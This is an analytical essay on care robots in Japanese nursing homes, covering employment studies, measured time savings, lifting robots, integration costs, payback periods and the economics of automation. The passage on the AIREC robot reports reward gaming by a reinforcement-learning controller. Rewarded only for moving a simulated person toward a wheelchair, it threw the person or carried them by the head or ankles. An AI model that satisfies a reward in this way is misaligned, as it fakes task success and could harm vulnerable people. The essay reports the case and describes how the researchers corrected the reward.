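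The weak point is the assumption that the plans affected staffing only through robots. Prefectures built their plans from those of their municipalities, so an area full of ambitious, growing nursing homes might have planned for more robots and hired more carers without one causing the other. The money came from a wider fund for improving care, which could also pay for recruitment. The researchers account for whether a prefecture subsidised recruitment, but not for how much it spent. With only 47 prefectures, a test for differences between them can easily miss an important one.

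The size of the estimates is another reason for doubt. The average home had 42 care workers, so an increase of 32% means about 13 more people. It is hard to see how a bed sensor could lead a home to hire that many, even part-time, when the government fixes the prices homes charge, the main type of home was already about 97% full, and the study found no significant effect on revenue. The estimates are also hard to reconcile with each other, because the average home had about 12 non-regular care workers, and nearly tripling them would add about 23 people, far more than 13.

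Eggleston and colleagues argue that the two columns differ because homes with recruitment problems were more likely to buy robots, which hides the benefit in the simpler comparison. That is plausible, but the subsidy estimate for care workers is more than six times the simple one, and an unmeasured difference between prefectures could produce the same pattern.

The finding about retention has similar problems. About a third of managers said keeping staff was difficult, so the estimated 26-point fall in that share would eliminate most of the reported difficulty. The margin of error puts the fall anywhere from about 2 to 50 points. Robots had no significant effect on how many care workers actually left.

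The evidence supports a more modest conclusion, that the first wave of care robots did not visibly reduce the number of people nursing homes employed. This is less certain for permanent staff, because the subsidy estimate for them ranges from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of about a quarter. It therefore can't rule out that homes were replacing permanent jobs with part-time ones. The title of Stanford's announcement, Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, is much firmer than the evidence supports, though the text qualifies the claim with the word "necessarily".

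Later data support the same conclusion. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, surveyed a group of Japanese homes repeatedly between 2020 and 2022, recording which robots they had and which tasks the robots did. When homes adopted robots, employment and retention tended to rise, especially among non-regular care workers and in homes with monitoring robots. Because the study followed the same homes over time, permanent differences between homes cannot explain this result, as they could in the 2017 survey. However, some homes could have hired staff and bought robots in the same year because they were expanding.

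Lee and colleagues also found that as robots did a larger share of particular tasks, carers moved their effort to tasks that need a "human touch". Homes with robots restrained residents less often and had fewer pressure ulcers, the sores people develop from lying too long in one position. But homes with mobility robots had more falls, perhaps because frail residents were trying to move around more. These are associations, and better-managed homes may be more likely to have both robots and healthier residents. Still, they suggest that the labour saved may have gone into other care rather than into job cuts.

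### How unmet demand absorbs saved labour

Most care providers want more workers than they can find, so the first hours that a machine saves replace workers who were never there. Suppose a nursing home needs 50 carers and can recruit only 42. A machine that saves 10% of carers' time reduces the need to 45, and the home still employs all 42. It will start cutting posts only when the saving exceeds 16%. In general,

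employment = the smaller of S and D × (1 − s)

where S is the number of carers the home can recruit, D is the number it would need without the machine, and s is the share of their time the machine saves. Until s is larger than the shortage, employment depends only on recruitment. If the machine also makes the job less exhausting, S may rise, and a home could then employ more people because of a device that saves labour.

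Eggleston and colleagues cite an official projection that Japan as a whole will be short of 570,000 care workers in 2040, about a fifth of the number it will need. Machines would have to save more than a fifth of carers' time before Japan needed fewer carers than it is expected to recruit.

Japanese nursing homes can't easily end their shortage of workers by raising wages, as employers in an ordinary market would, because the government sets their prices. In 2017, the average care worker earned 965 yen an hour, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen, and care had about twice as many vacancies per applicant as the economy as a whole. The shortage will therefore last until the government is willing to pay more, and until then it protects carers' jobs from machines.

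The argument applies far less to supermarkets. They have no backlog of shopping waiting to be scanned, so if self-checkouts halve the time cashiers spend per customer, a shop soon needs fewer cashiers. Call centres are in between. Many callers give up waiting, and companies can use the time they first save to answer them, but once every caller gets through, further savings reduce the need for staff. This difference helps explain why the number of American cashiers and customer service representatives has fallen while the number of carers has not.

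However, the need for care protects jobs only if someone pays for them. A government short of money may decline to fund as many carers as officials calculate the population needs. It could then use the savings from a new machine to cut the budget, and posts would disappear while residents still waited for help. British radiology departments, for example, have had hiring freezes despite staff shortages.

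Vacancies are also a misleading measure of unmet demand. *Direct Care Workers in the United States*, by PHI, an American research and campaign group for care workers, projects 9.7 million job openings in direct care between 2024 and 2034. Most of these would replace workers who change occupation or stop working, and would not add to the number of carers. Many workers leave because median earnings are just under $26,000 a year. With almost a million openings a year, employers who bought machines that saved labour could reduce their workforce quickly without dismissing anyone.

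Japanese nursing homes would have employed everyone they could recruit even without care robots. The job figures rule out mass displacement so far, but researchers would need to measure carers' hours per resident to find out whether the robots do much of the work.

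## Why do working machines take over so little of a care job?

A care worker does a dozen different tasks in a shift, and most machines help with only one. The tasks also vary in how hard they are for a machine, which economists call task heterogeneity. A machine can therefore work as its maker promised and still leave almost the whole job to the carer.

### What fills a shift

In the summer of 2025, care workers at 12 private care homes in Japan recorded what they did, minute by minute, on five weekdays. The health ministry published the results, scaled to an eight-hour shift, in March 2026.

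| Activity | Minutes | Share of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Toileting | 60 | 13% |
| Lifting, moving and repositioning residents | 45 | 9% |
| Helping residents get up or go to bed, and talking with them | 19 | 4% |
| Difficult behaviour, rehabilitation and medical care | 10 | 2% |
| Other direct care | 93 | 19% |
| Rounds and walking between rooms | 20 | 4% |
| Records and communication with colleagues | 40 | 8% |
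| Care plans and handling devices | 4 | 1% |
| Other support work | 106 | 22% |
| Breaks | 42 | 9% |
| Spare, miscellaneous and unrecorded time | 41 | 9% |

Washing and meals are not listed separately and presumably make up much of "other direct care", while cleaning and bed-making presumably fall under "other support work". More than a third of the residents needed relatively little help, so staff in special nursing homes probably spend more of the day on lifting and toileting.

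These figures limit the time any single machine can save. The saving is the task's share of the shift multiplied by the fraction of the task that the machine removes. If a machine halves the time spent on a task that fills 10% of an eight-hour shift, it saves 5% of the shift, or 24 minutes. Even a robot that did all the lifting without supervision would save these workers only 45 minutes a shift.

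Savings from different machines add up slowly. If machines halved the time spent on lifting, toileting, rounds and records, they would save about 83 minutes, or 17% of the shift. That is less than the 20% cut in working time the Japanese government wants by 2040.

### Tasks that happen together

The table makes the tasks look more separate than they are. A carer who washes a resident also sees whether the skin over the hips is red, notices a wince when an arm goes up, and hears whether the resident is more confused than yesterday. These observations take almost no extra time, because the carer is already with the resident.

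While washing someone, a carer also checks their skin, mood and pain. If a machine does the washing, someone has to make these checks separately. Suppose washing takes 20 minutes of a carer's time and a machine reduces that to 5. If the separate check takes another 5 minutes, the machine saves 10 minutes instead of 15. The check may also be worse, since the carer no longer moves the person's limbs and may not find out which ones hurt.

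Night rounds are easier to split into separate tasks, which helps explain why sensors have spread. A sensor can show that a resident is asleep, but staff still have to change a wet pad. In *令和６年度介護ロボット実用化促進事業委託における集計及び分析業務* (2025), Kanagawa University of Human Services analysed a trial of sensors for Kanagawa Prefecture. It estimated that staff made fewer scheduled rounds but more visits to residents who were getting up or needed the toilet. The changes were too small to rule out chance, but they fit the university's suggestion that these visits had replaced scheduled rounds.

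Some homes in the health ministry's 2025 trial had trouble separating tasks. One used a system that checks medicines by scanning a code for each resident. If staff opened it before reaching the right person, it could scan another resident's code on the way. The home told staff to open it only at the resident's side and to do nothing else while giving out medicines. These instructions are sensible, but carers normally save time by doing two things at once.

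Another home had divided bathing among different workers, with some fetching residents, some undressing them and some washing them. Coordinating the handovers was difficult, so the home planned to have one carer stay with each resident throughout, while other staff helped only with bringing residents to the bath. If people find it hard to hand a half-undressed resident to a colleague, a machine that does only the middle part of the job will create the same difficulty.

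### Moving someone from bed to wheelchair

Lifting people is an obvious job for a robot because it is frequent, exhausting and bad for carers' backs. Japanese carers do it about 40 times a day on average, according to *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng. The robot has to slide its arms between the resident and the mattress, take the weight, turn, lower the resident into a narrow seat, and pull its arms out.

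The weight is the easiest part of lifting a person to calculate. The turning force, or torque, on the robot's shoulders is the person's weight multiplied by the horizontal distance from the shoulders to the person's centre of mass. For a 60-kilogram person half a metre away, that is 60 × 9.8 × 0.5, or about 290 newton-metres, shared between two arms. The load also tips the robot forward, so it needs a heavy or wide base, which is awkward in a small bedroom.

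A person is also a much less predictable load than a box. Their head may fall back, a knee may bend or an arm may swing out, and each movement shifts their weight. If their centre of mass moves 10 centimetres further from the robot's shoulders, the torque rises by a fifth. A frightened resident may grab the bed rail, and a robot that continues its planned movement will then pull against their arm.

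The robot also has to avoid hurting the resident's skin. A 60-kilogram person weighs about 590 newtons. If 600 square centimetres of padded arm support that weight, the average pressure is about 1 newton per square centimetre. If the person rolls onto a sixth of that area, the pressure is six times as high. Old skin can tear when something presses on it or drags it sideways. Gripping harder makes a fall less likely but increases the pressure. A human carer feels the resistance, hears a gasp and adjusts mid-lift.

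Failures matter more in care work than in a warehouse. A robot that lifted patients 40 times a day and succeeded 99.9% of the time would still fail about 15 times a year. Most failures might be harmless stops, but a single fall can break a hip. Tests on people therefore have to start cautiously, which slows learning.

### The AIREC demonstration

In *Into My Arms*, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) describe how AIREC, a humanoid robot on wheels, moved a very light medical mannequin from a hospital bed to a wheelchair with no human intervention. They believe it is the first humanoid to do so. In earlier humanoid systems, a carer had to do key parts of the job.

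The team trained the control program by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements in a simulation and receives a numerical reward for good results. This is difficult because AIREC has 35 independent ways of moving, the simulated person has 15, and the program has to send new commands 30 times a second.

A simpler version of the program received a reward for moving a simulated person closer to the wheelchair. Its methods included throwing the person, lifting them by the head or one thigh, and carrying them upside down by the ankles. These methods satisfied the reward, which left out most of what a carer means by moving someone. When the wheelchair was further away, only one of five training runs succeeded.

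Miller and colleagues then rewarded the program for keeping chosen points on the robot close to chosen points on the person's body, partly to make the hold more comfortable. They withheld the reward for transport whenever the robot lost close contact, so throwing the person no longer earned that reward. They also gave the program a rough path from the bed to the chair, which it could later improve on. With these changes, it learned to carry people in much the same way in every run, after about an hour of training on one consumer graphics card.

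In simulation, the method worked for people 115 to 180 centimetres tall and weighing 11 to 33 kilograms. The researchers also imitated spasms by pushing the simulated person's chest at random with forces of 300 to 500 newtons, roughly the weight of 30 to 50 kilograms. The program learned to hold the person more tightly, with one hand over the shoulder. A tighter hold helps guard against a fall, but it is also harder on the skin.

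The physical test was much easier. The mannequin was 155 centimetres tall and weighed 15 kilograms, and Ifeng reports that the team loosely fastened its wrists and knees to make it easier to control. AIREC's joints limit it to about 35 kilograms, according to the paper. Ifeng reports that its shoulders are too weak for people over about 50 kilograms, and most adults weigh more than that.

AIREC also replayed movements that the program had worked out in simulation, without adjusting them to what happened during the lift. The simulated robot could react to a spasm, but the replay did not test whether the real one could. Nobody has yet shown that AIREC can respond safely when a real person twists, grabs or cries out. This is probably a bigger problem than its weak shoulders, since ordinary hoists already lift heavy adults.

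### Moravec's paradox

People tend to judge a task's difficulty by the effort it takes them, which is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. Others named this observation Moravec's paradox.

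Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly were less likely to survive. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it difficult perhaps more because our species has had little practice than because it is inherently hard. Seeing a fold in a sheet and sliding a hand under someone's back feel easy only because the brain does the work without our noticing.

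A more practical reason for the gap today is also a lack of training data. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text that people had already written for other purposes, but nobody has comparable records of how hard a carer presses, where, and how the resident responds. Simulation can supply some of the missing practice, as it did for AIREC, but only if the simulated body behaves enough like a real one.

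The paradox describes a pattern that need not last. Reinforcement learning has already produced superhuman results in drone racing and parkour by four-legged robots, as Miller and colleagues point out, but humanoids that learn to handle objects this way have improved less. A drone or four-legged robot typically has 6 to 12 independent ways of moving and has to move only itself, while a humanoid often has 30 or more and must also control whatever it is holding.

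### How many minutes do machines save?

The best-known figures on time savings come from the health ministry's trials in the 2022 financial year, which compared workers' time before and after their care homes introduced a device. The trials also tested the use of care assistants, who take over work such as cleaning, bed-making and clearing meals.

| What the home introduced | Work measured | Change per worker |
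|---|---|---|
| Monitoring sensors | Direct care and rounds at night | 17 minutes less |
| Record software | Records and communication | 6 minutes less |
| Wearable transfer aids | Direct care and putting on the device | 5 minutes less |
| Toileting devices | Toileting | 3 minutes less |
| Non-wearable transfer aids | Direct care and preparing the device | 12 minutes more |
| Care assistants | Care workers' support work | 13 minutes less |

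According to the health ministry, sensors saved an average of 17 minutes in a ten-hour night across 38 homes, or about 3% of the night. Record software saved an average of six minutes in an eight-hour shift across nine homes, or just over 1% of the shift. Human assistants relieved care workers of about twice as much work as the software did, though of a different kind.

Time savings also vary widely between homes, which averages don't show. When the health ministry combined results from 152 homes with sensors, at least one in six had no reduction in the time spent on direct care and rounds. In the Kanagawa trial, the university compared whole homes and estimated that sensors reduced direct care by 3.4 minutes and support work by 4.9 minutes, but neither result was statistically significant. Among workers who recorded their time both before and after, the reductions were 4.4 and 9.2 minutes,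 and both were significant. But the trial had no homes without sensors for comparison, so something else could have caused the reductions.

The ministry's sensor trials also measured the effects only two or three months after installation, as the Japan Research Institute, a think tank, points out in *ロボット介護機器の社会実装に向けたエビデンス基盤構築のための調査* (2025). Savings might grow as staff get used to the equipment, or shrink once the trials' advisers have left.

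Transfer aids that staff do not wear took more time than they saved, because a carer had to prepare the machine and then still do much of the moving. A later trial at five homes did save time, because the machine allowed one carer, instead of two, to help a resident to the toilet. The health ministry calculated that the staff time spent moving the resident fell from 17.2 minutes per visit (8.6 for each of two carers) to 8.2 minutes.

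Moving the resident therefore took almost as long as before, and nearly all of the saving came from freeing the second carer. A home that already uses one carer for the job would save little. Using the machines to free a second carer is promising, but the evidence comes from only five residents and 29 toilet visits. Across all staff in the trial, time spent moving and toileting residents increased.

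Staff may also leave a machine unused. One home in the health ministry's 2025 trial had a lift but used it for only one resident, and staff sometimes moved that person by hand because they were short of time. Lifting by hand may be bad for staff, since the university reports that transfer aids reduced back pain by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale in the Kanagawa trial.

For *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term care in Japan* (2021), Vogt and König toured four care homes in 2019 and interviewed their managers. They concluded that information technology saved time, mainly on paperwork, while robots had some potential to reduce physical strain but often required staff to make extra adjustments. Four homes are a small sample, but the finding fits the trials. It also falls far short of what a senior member of Japan's governing party expected in 2006, when he insisted to one of the researchers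 that the country's success with such technology would prevent any shortage of care workers.

### Why saved minutes rarely become fewer staff

Suppose a machine saves each carer 24 minutes a shift, three minutes at a time. Six carers on duty would save 144 minutes between them, less than a third of one person's shift, so the manager couldn't roster one fewer carer. The savings may also come at times when they aren't useful. A home needs most of its staff when everyone wants to get up at once, so minutes saved in mid-afternoon don't reduce the number it needs at seven in the morning.

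Night staffing is even less flexible, because two workers who each save 17 minutes must still both be there in case two residents need help at the same time. One home in the health ministry's 2025 trial reported that sensors had reduced its rounds, but that there was no other work to do at that hour, so it decided to use the time to analyse accidents and near misses. That may well make residents safer, but it doesn't reduce the number of workers needed on the shift.

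Managers can combine the fragments by reorganising the work. In a trial at 12 homes run by one company, staff used several technologies together, and the homes assigned much of the support work to dedicated staff. The health ministry reports that care workers' daytime working time fell to 76% of the original total. But these support workers spent time equal to 17% of that total, and care assistants another 1%. Total working time therefore fell by only about 6%, because other staff took over most of the work that care workers no longer did.

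At night, the same homes cut working time by 13% without separate support workers, partly by moving some work to the daytime. Three other companies then tried the approach, and their daytime working time fell to 87%, 77% and 96% of its earlier level. The company with the smallest reduction had not assigned support work to particular staff. This suggests that reorganisation mattered at least as much as the machines, although that company tested only one home.

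In the 2025 trial, reorganisation gave residents more attention. Care workers' support work fell from 106 to 75 minutes a shift, while their direct care rose from 227 to 252. These figures exclude support work the homes had assigned to others. Time spent on records hardly changed, and time spent setting up and checking devices rose from 2 minutes to 5, according to the health ministry.

### What a general-purpose robot would change

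These limits apply much less to a robot that could do many tasks. It could lift a resident, change the bed, take away the laundry and go to the next room without anyone fetching it or setting it up. Instead of saving six carers 24 minutes each, it might take over an entire round, so the manager could plan a shift with one person fewer. Care homes might see little effect from robots for years and then a large one in a short time, so the modest results of single-purpose machines would be a poor guide to what more general robots could do.

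This is a good reply to the argument about the variety of care tasks, and developers are working towards such robots. Ifeng reports that a company in Shenzhen has launched humanoid robots to help with toileting, bathing, feeding, dressing, walking and transfers, and that care homes in several places are trying similar products. AIREC is part of a Japanese government programme that aims to have general-purpose robots working alongside people in care by 2050. Its next target is a robot that can change a nappy by 2030. But a robot that helps with six tasks may still need a carer beside it for all six, and it would then save very little labour.

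Convincing evidence would come from one robot doing several of these tasks through whole shifts in an ordinary care home, with residents of normal weight. Its developers would have to count every time a carer stepped in and every minute a remote operator controlled it. Without those counts, the robot could appear to save work that it had only moved elsewhere, as happened with some automated shops and drive-throughs. Researchers would also need to compare the home's staff hours per resident with those in similar homes over at least a year.

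Showing that a lifting robot is reliable will take a lot of testing. Suppose it must fail less than once a year at 40 lifts a day, or once in 14,600 lifts. To be 95% confident that it meets that standard, testers would need to see about 44,000 lifts in a row without a failure. Ten robots working at that rate could complete them in about four months, so the testing is feasible once a robot is safe enough to try.

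General-purpose robots may make a difference even if they can't lift residents, because they could do much of the support work without touching anyone. Support work took 106 minutes of the average shift, or 22%, in the 2025 survey. Robots could first save enough hours to change a rota by cleaning and making beds, where a mistake like dropping a pillowcase does no harm.

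## What does a machine cost after it has been bought?

A care home that buys a machine then has to store, clean and repair it, connect it to other equipment, change the daily routine to suit it, and train staff to use it. Market forecasts rarely include these integration costs. Many of these tasks also take staff time, which is often what the home bought the machine to save.

### Three robots in one care home

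The anthropologist James Wright studied these costs over seven months in a public care home he calls Sakura, in Kanagawa Prefecture near Tokyo. It had 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89 and more than half of whom used wheelchairs. Wright first observed how staff worked without robots, then watched them try the lifting robot Hug, the robot seal Paro and the humanoid Pepper. He had already spent three months with the engineers who ran the government's care-robot programme, as he explains in *Relatives and Robots*, an interview with Danely. Sakura borrowed the robots for six-week trials, so the costs Wright saw were almost entirely integration costs.

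Hug looked like the most useful of the three, since more than 80% of the care workers had back pain. But according to *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, Hundt's (2024) review of Wright's book, staff had to bring it to the resident before every lift, and it was too large for some rooms and corridors. Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan* mentions 400 lifts a day, apparently across the whole home. If fetching Hug and putting it away added two minutes to each lift, staff would spend more than 13 extra hours a day on lifting. Even if they used it for one lift in ten, they would lose 80 minutes a day. Staff also wanted to lift residents with their own hands, and one said that Hug moved people "like a piece of luggage".

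Paro was easier to carry, but staff had to watch how residents used it. One resident with dementia, whom Wright calls Ito, became so attached to the seal that she wanted to eat with it and take it to her room, and she spoke to people less often. Some staff thought Paro was good for her, while others worried that it was making her dementia worse. Hundt objects that Wright paid too little attention to how residents saw the robots, and that Ito may have found the seal soothing. If so, Paro helped her more than some staff believed, but they still had to spend time supervising its use.

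Pepper was meant to help with recreation. According to Marshall's (2023) *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*, Wright found that residents got little from any of the robots unless staff also took part. A carer who has to start Pepper, explain it to the residents and encourage them to join in cannot do other work during that time.

In an article that Ross Clennett quotes on his blog, Wright says the robots created work for staff, who had to move them, start them up, clean them, explain them repeatedly to residents, monitor them during use and put them away. Each robot did only the middle of a task, so a carer had to start and finish it every time. Sakura's manager concluded that none of the three robots had saved enough work, and the home kept none of them.

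The staff were open to other technology. They already kept records on iPads, and the home later adopted robot vacuum cleaners. These also need emptying and charging, but carers don't have to stay beside them or reassure residents while they run, and they did a job the staff did not want.

### How much one home can show

A single home with 37 carers is a weak basis for estimating what robots cost elsewhere. Its rooms may have been unusually small, or its staff unusually attached to lifting by hand. But Wright found similar problems when he interviewed managers and staff at several other homes that had bought robots. People there had largely stopped using the robots within a few months. Vogt and König's visits to four other homes gave similar evidence.

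The six-week trial was also short. Staff need the most training and make the most mistakes at the start. An expert on a panel that the Mitsubishi Research Institute convened in 2020 to review the state programme warned that nobody masters these machines immediately. Staff at Sakura might have become faster with more practice. They were also using an early version of Hug. Its maker, FUJI, put it on sale in April 2016 and released new models in 2018 and 2019.

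The choice of robots matters even more, because Sakura's trials did not include bed sensors, which are far more common in Japanese care homes than any of the three robots. Wright's study explains why robots that staff have to handle can add work, but it would be a poor guide to the cost of care technology as a whole.

### Prices and abandoned machines

In its 2025 survey, the health ministry asked far more providers what they had paid for each type of equipment and whether they still used it.

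| Equipment | Mean price (yen) | Median price (yen) | Buyers no longer using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring sensors | 254,000 | 150,000 | 1.8% |
| Communication devices | 394,000 | 250,000 | 18.8% |
| Toileting aids | 418,000 | 330,000 | 12.8% |
| Walking and mobility aids | 518,000 | 500,000 | 11.8% |
| Transfer aids | 570,000 | 474,000 | 18.7% |
| Bathing aids | 3,318,000 | 2,667,000 | 2.7% |
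| Work-support software (whole system) | 4,654,000 | 2,500,000 | 0.3% |

These prices cover only the equipment, not training, building work or staff time. About a third of the buyers of physical devices and more than half of the software buyers gave no price. A few expensive purchases raise most of the means, so the medians are a better guide to what a typical buyer paid.

The purchase price does not explain which machines providers abandon. Bathing aids cost almost six times as much as transfer aids, but buyers were about one-seventh as likely to have stopped using them. Communication devices were cheaper than transfer aids, and buyers gave them up just as often. Providers have a strong reason to keep using a bath that cost millions of yen, but they also keep using sensors, the cheapest devices in the table. The need to fetch a lifting robot each time better explains why providers abandon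 it, since sensors and baths stay in one place.

Many sensors are also new, so providers have had less time to abandon them. But sensors were already almost two-thirds as common in 2022 as in 2025. Even if all the providers that abandoned sensors had bought them by 2022, they would make up only about 3% of those early buyers.

A device that stays in use can still lead to further spending. One home told the ministry that it had put a sensor on every bed, but some residents set off alerts so often that staff kept having to visit them. It bought cameras so that staff could see what was happening before they walked to the room. Another home liked its two-way radios but found that repairing one dropped in water could cost as much as buying a new one. A third reorganised its shifts around technology, which made the rota harder to plan, so it used scheduling software.

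### What puts other providers off

The ministry also asked 1,292 providers that had none of the listed equipment why they had not bought any. They could choose several reasons.

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Purchase cost | 67.9% |
| Running cost | 48.8% |
| Need for training and reorganised work | 36.1% |
| Difficulty choosing a device that suits their problems | 32.1% |
| Storage, preparation and maintenance | 30.0% |
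| No problem that requires a device | 29.3% |
| No device that suits the reality of their work | 27.9% |
| Too little evidence of the benefits | 24.2% |
| Reluctance to use such devices | 8.0% |

The purchase price is the most common obstacle, but nearly half of these providers also worried about running costs, and about a third about training or upkeep. Providers may also call a machine "too expensive" because it is not useful enough to justify its price. Almost half of the 870 providers that had never applied for a subsidy said there was no device they wanted to buy, so lower prices alone would be unlikely to persuade them.

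Lower prices do help when the product is useful. The Mitsubishi Research Institute's panel heard that some machines sold better after their makers cut prices to a level that care homes would accept. But it also heard that no usable device was worth its cost, and that homes would already be using a really good product if one existed. That was too harsh even in 2020, when sensors were already spreading, but it was closer to the truth for lifting robots.

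### When would bed sensors pay for themselves?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what a home does with the time it saves. The payback period, in years, is

T = C / (h × f × w − m)

where C is the purchase cost, h is the number of staff hours saved each year, f is the fraction of those hours that the home stops paying for, w is the cost of an hour's work and m is the yearly running cost. If the number below the line is zero or negative, the machine never pays for itself.

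Suppose a home buys sensors for 50 beds at 250,000 yen each, or 12.5 million yen. Three carers work each night, and the sensors save each of them 17 minutes a night, the average in the ministry's trials. Suppose also that an hour of work costs the home 2,000 yen, including the employer's social insurance contributions, and that yearly running costs are 5% of the purchase price. The sensors then save 3 × 17 × 365 minutes a year, or about 310 hours, worth about 620,000 yen.

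| Case | Wages saved per year (yen) | Running cost per year (yen) | Payback period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every saved minute cuts paid time, no running costs | 620,000 | 0 | 20 years |
| The same, with running costs | 620,000 | 625,000 | Never |
| Sensors at the median price of 150,000 yen | 620,000 | 375,000 | 31 years |
| The home still pays for all the saved minutes | 0 | 625,000 | Never |
| The home employs one fewer carer each night | 7,300,000 | 625,000 | Under 2 years |

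The first three cases are generous, because a manager can rarely send someone home 17 minutes early in the middle of the night. If the home keeps paying for the same hours, f is zero and the sensors never recover their cost in cash, however low their price. If they let the home run each ten-hour night with two carers instead of three, they pay for themselves in less than two years. Payback therefore depends on whether the home can remove a whole post, and only 3.3% of sensor users had cut their night staff.

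If the home cut no posts, the sensors would have to save 3.1 million yen a year to pay for themselves in five years. Each of the three carers would need to save about 86 minutes a night, five times the average in the trials, and the home would have to turn all that time into lower pay costs.

Most buyers also want sensors for other reasons. In the survey, 86.2% had hoped to reduce the strain on staff and 79.6% to prevent accidents and near misses, compared with 78.2% who had hoped for efficiency. Afterwards, 73.9% said the sensors had helped with accidents. These benefits can be worth a lot of money, since a broken hip is expensive and a carer who resigns is hard to replace, but the savings may go to hospitals or insurers instead of the home. Among 3,162 providers that received a special fee for using technology, 61.2% said staff were under less strain, but only 10.0% said their finances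 had improved.

A care home that buys sensors for safety or comfort treats them more like better mattresses than a replacement for labour. It will buy them when it has money to spare, so a forecast based on sensors paying for themselves through lower wage costs will overestimate sales growth.

### Why low pay and small size weaken the case

A machine that saves an hour of work saves whatever that hour costs. If carers in the example cost 4,000 yen an hour instead of 2,000, the payback period, ignoring running costs, would fall from 20 years to 10. Low pay makes carers scarce, which makes care robots appealing, but it also makes each hour a robot saves worth less to the employer.

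The calculation undervalues the time saved if a home cannot hire enough staff at the wages it can afford. One of the homes that Vogt and König visited had shrunk to fewer than 20 residents because of a severe labour shortage. If sensors let such a home look after one more person, an hour saved is worth part of that person's fees, which could be far more than an hour's pay. This is probably the best financial argument for care technology in Japan, but it depends on machines saving enough hours, at the right times of day, for the home to accept another resident.

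Small providers have a further disadvantage because some costs hardly change with size. The median work-support system costs 2.5 million yen, which is 25,000 yen per resident for a provider with 100 residents but about 139,000 yen for a group home with 18. A small home would probably buy a cheaper system, but its manager would still have to compare products, set one up and rewrite the routine, possibly alone.

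Reorganising work takes time that busy providers do not have. In the survey, 75.0% of residential and overnight services had a committee for improving how they worked, compared with 30.7% of services that send staff to people's homes. The gap is partly because the first group had a legal duty to set one up. But among all providers without a committee, 42.1% said their staff already had too much to do, which was the most common reason given.

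### Why health technologies fail to spread

Health services in other countries also abandon technologies that seemed promising. In *Beyond Adoption* (2017), Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues developed a framework to explain why. They reviewed earlier theories and followed six technology programmes in Britain, including video appointments, alarms worn around the neck and satellite trackers for people with dementia. The framework's name, NASSS, stands for non-adoption, abandonment, and difficulty with scale-up (moving from a small trial to normal use in one place), spread (reaching other places) and sustainability (lasting).

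The framework divides the possible causes among seven areas. The last column of this table applies them to Hug at Sakura.

| Area | What matters | Hug at Sakura |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | How varied and predictable people's needs are | Almost all residents had dementia or a significant disability |
| Technology | Whether it works reliably and suits the setting | Too large for some rooms and corridors |
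| Value | Whether it is worth making and worth buying | Protection for carers' backs, but at a high price |
| Adopters | Whether staff, patients and families will use it | Staff preferred to lift by hand |
| Organisation | Whether it can change its routines and pay for the work involved | Carers had to move, clean and store the robot |
| Wider system | Regulation, payment and politics | The government funded development and set the home's prices |
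| Change over time | Whether people can adapt the technology and the service | The trial ended after six weeks |

Greenhalgh and colleagues rate each area as simple, complicated or complex. A complicated area has many parts but people can plan for them, while a complex one is unpredictable because changing one part alters the others. For example, installing sensors in 50 rooms is complicated, but changing how carers respond to alerts can be complex, since the response depends on the resident, the worker and what else is happening that night. In the programmes they studied, complicated technologies were hard to introduce but could succeed, while those that were complex in several areas rarely became part of normal care.

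This helps explain how forecasters can be right about a machine and wrong about its adoption. Engineers and investors mostly study the technology, which is one of the seven areas. Britain's telehealth plan, for example, failed mainly on value, although the equipment worked.

The framework is more useful for diagnosing problems than for predicting them. With seven areas to choose from, a researcher can find a plausible reason for almost any past failure. Two people may also disagree about whether an area is complicated or complex. Researchers could test the framework better by rating many technologies before launch and checking several years later whether those with more complex areas had spread less.

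### How much computer vision was worth buying

Economists have also tried to measure how often a technology that can do a task is worth its cost. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) studied computer vision, which is software that interprets images. According to their brief, *Which Tasks Are Cost-Effective to Automate with Computer Vision?* (2024), they surveyed workers to estimate how well a system would have to perform each task. They also estimated what kind of system could do that and whether a firm would save money by building and using it.

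Researchers studying computer vision give the example of a bakery whose five bakers check ingredients by eye. Each baker earns $48,000 a year and spends about 6% of the job on these checks, so a perfect system would save the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to develop and run one for a single bakery. Across the American economy, the researchers found that automation would save firms money on only 23% of the work that computer vision could do, measured by pay, mainly because the systems had large upfront costs (Fortune, 2024). Stackpole, summarising the research for MIT's business school, concluded that AI would still displace many jobs in the long run, but gradually.

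Like the bakery, care homes are small, their workers are poorly paid, and each visual task, such as checking whether someone has got out of bed, takes up a small part of the job. The main difference is that a care home would buy its system from a company that sells the same one to thousands of homes, rather than develop its own.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, allows for such sharing. It examined 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 people who knew the work. It estimates that a firm acting alone could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and that the share would rise sharply if one service supplied the whole economy. The new study uses a different method and lets firms automate part of a task, so the fall from 23% to 11% does not mean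 that computer vision has become less worthwhile.

Most of the savings for firms acting alone came from partial automation, because each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last. Suppose each doubling of the training data cuts a system's errors by a fifth. Reducing its error rate from 10% to 5% would then take about nine times as much data, but reducing it from 10% to 1% would take almost 1,300 times as much. A firm may do better to buy a cheaper, less accurate system and pay someone to deal with its mistakes. Bed sensors are already used this way. They raise an alert, and a carer decides what to do.

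Li and colleagues argue that sharing work between people and machines in this way will often be cheapest even in the long run. That depends on how good ready-made AI models become. A firm can now start with a general model that already interprets images fairly well, and the model may need little or no extra training for a particular task. Li and colleagues also found that when many firms share one service, those that adopt it typically automate most of the task. Forecasters who still use the 23% figure may therefore underestimate how much visual work is now worth automating.

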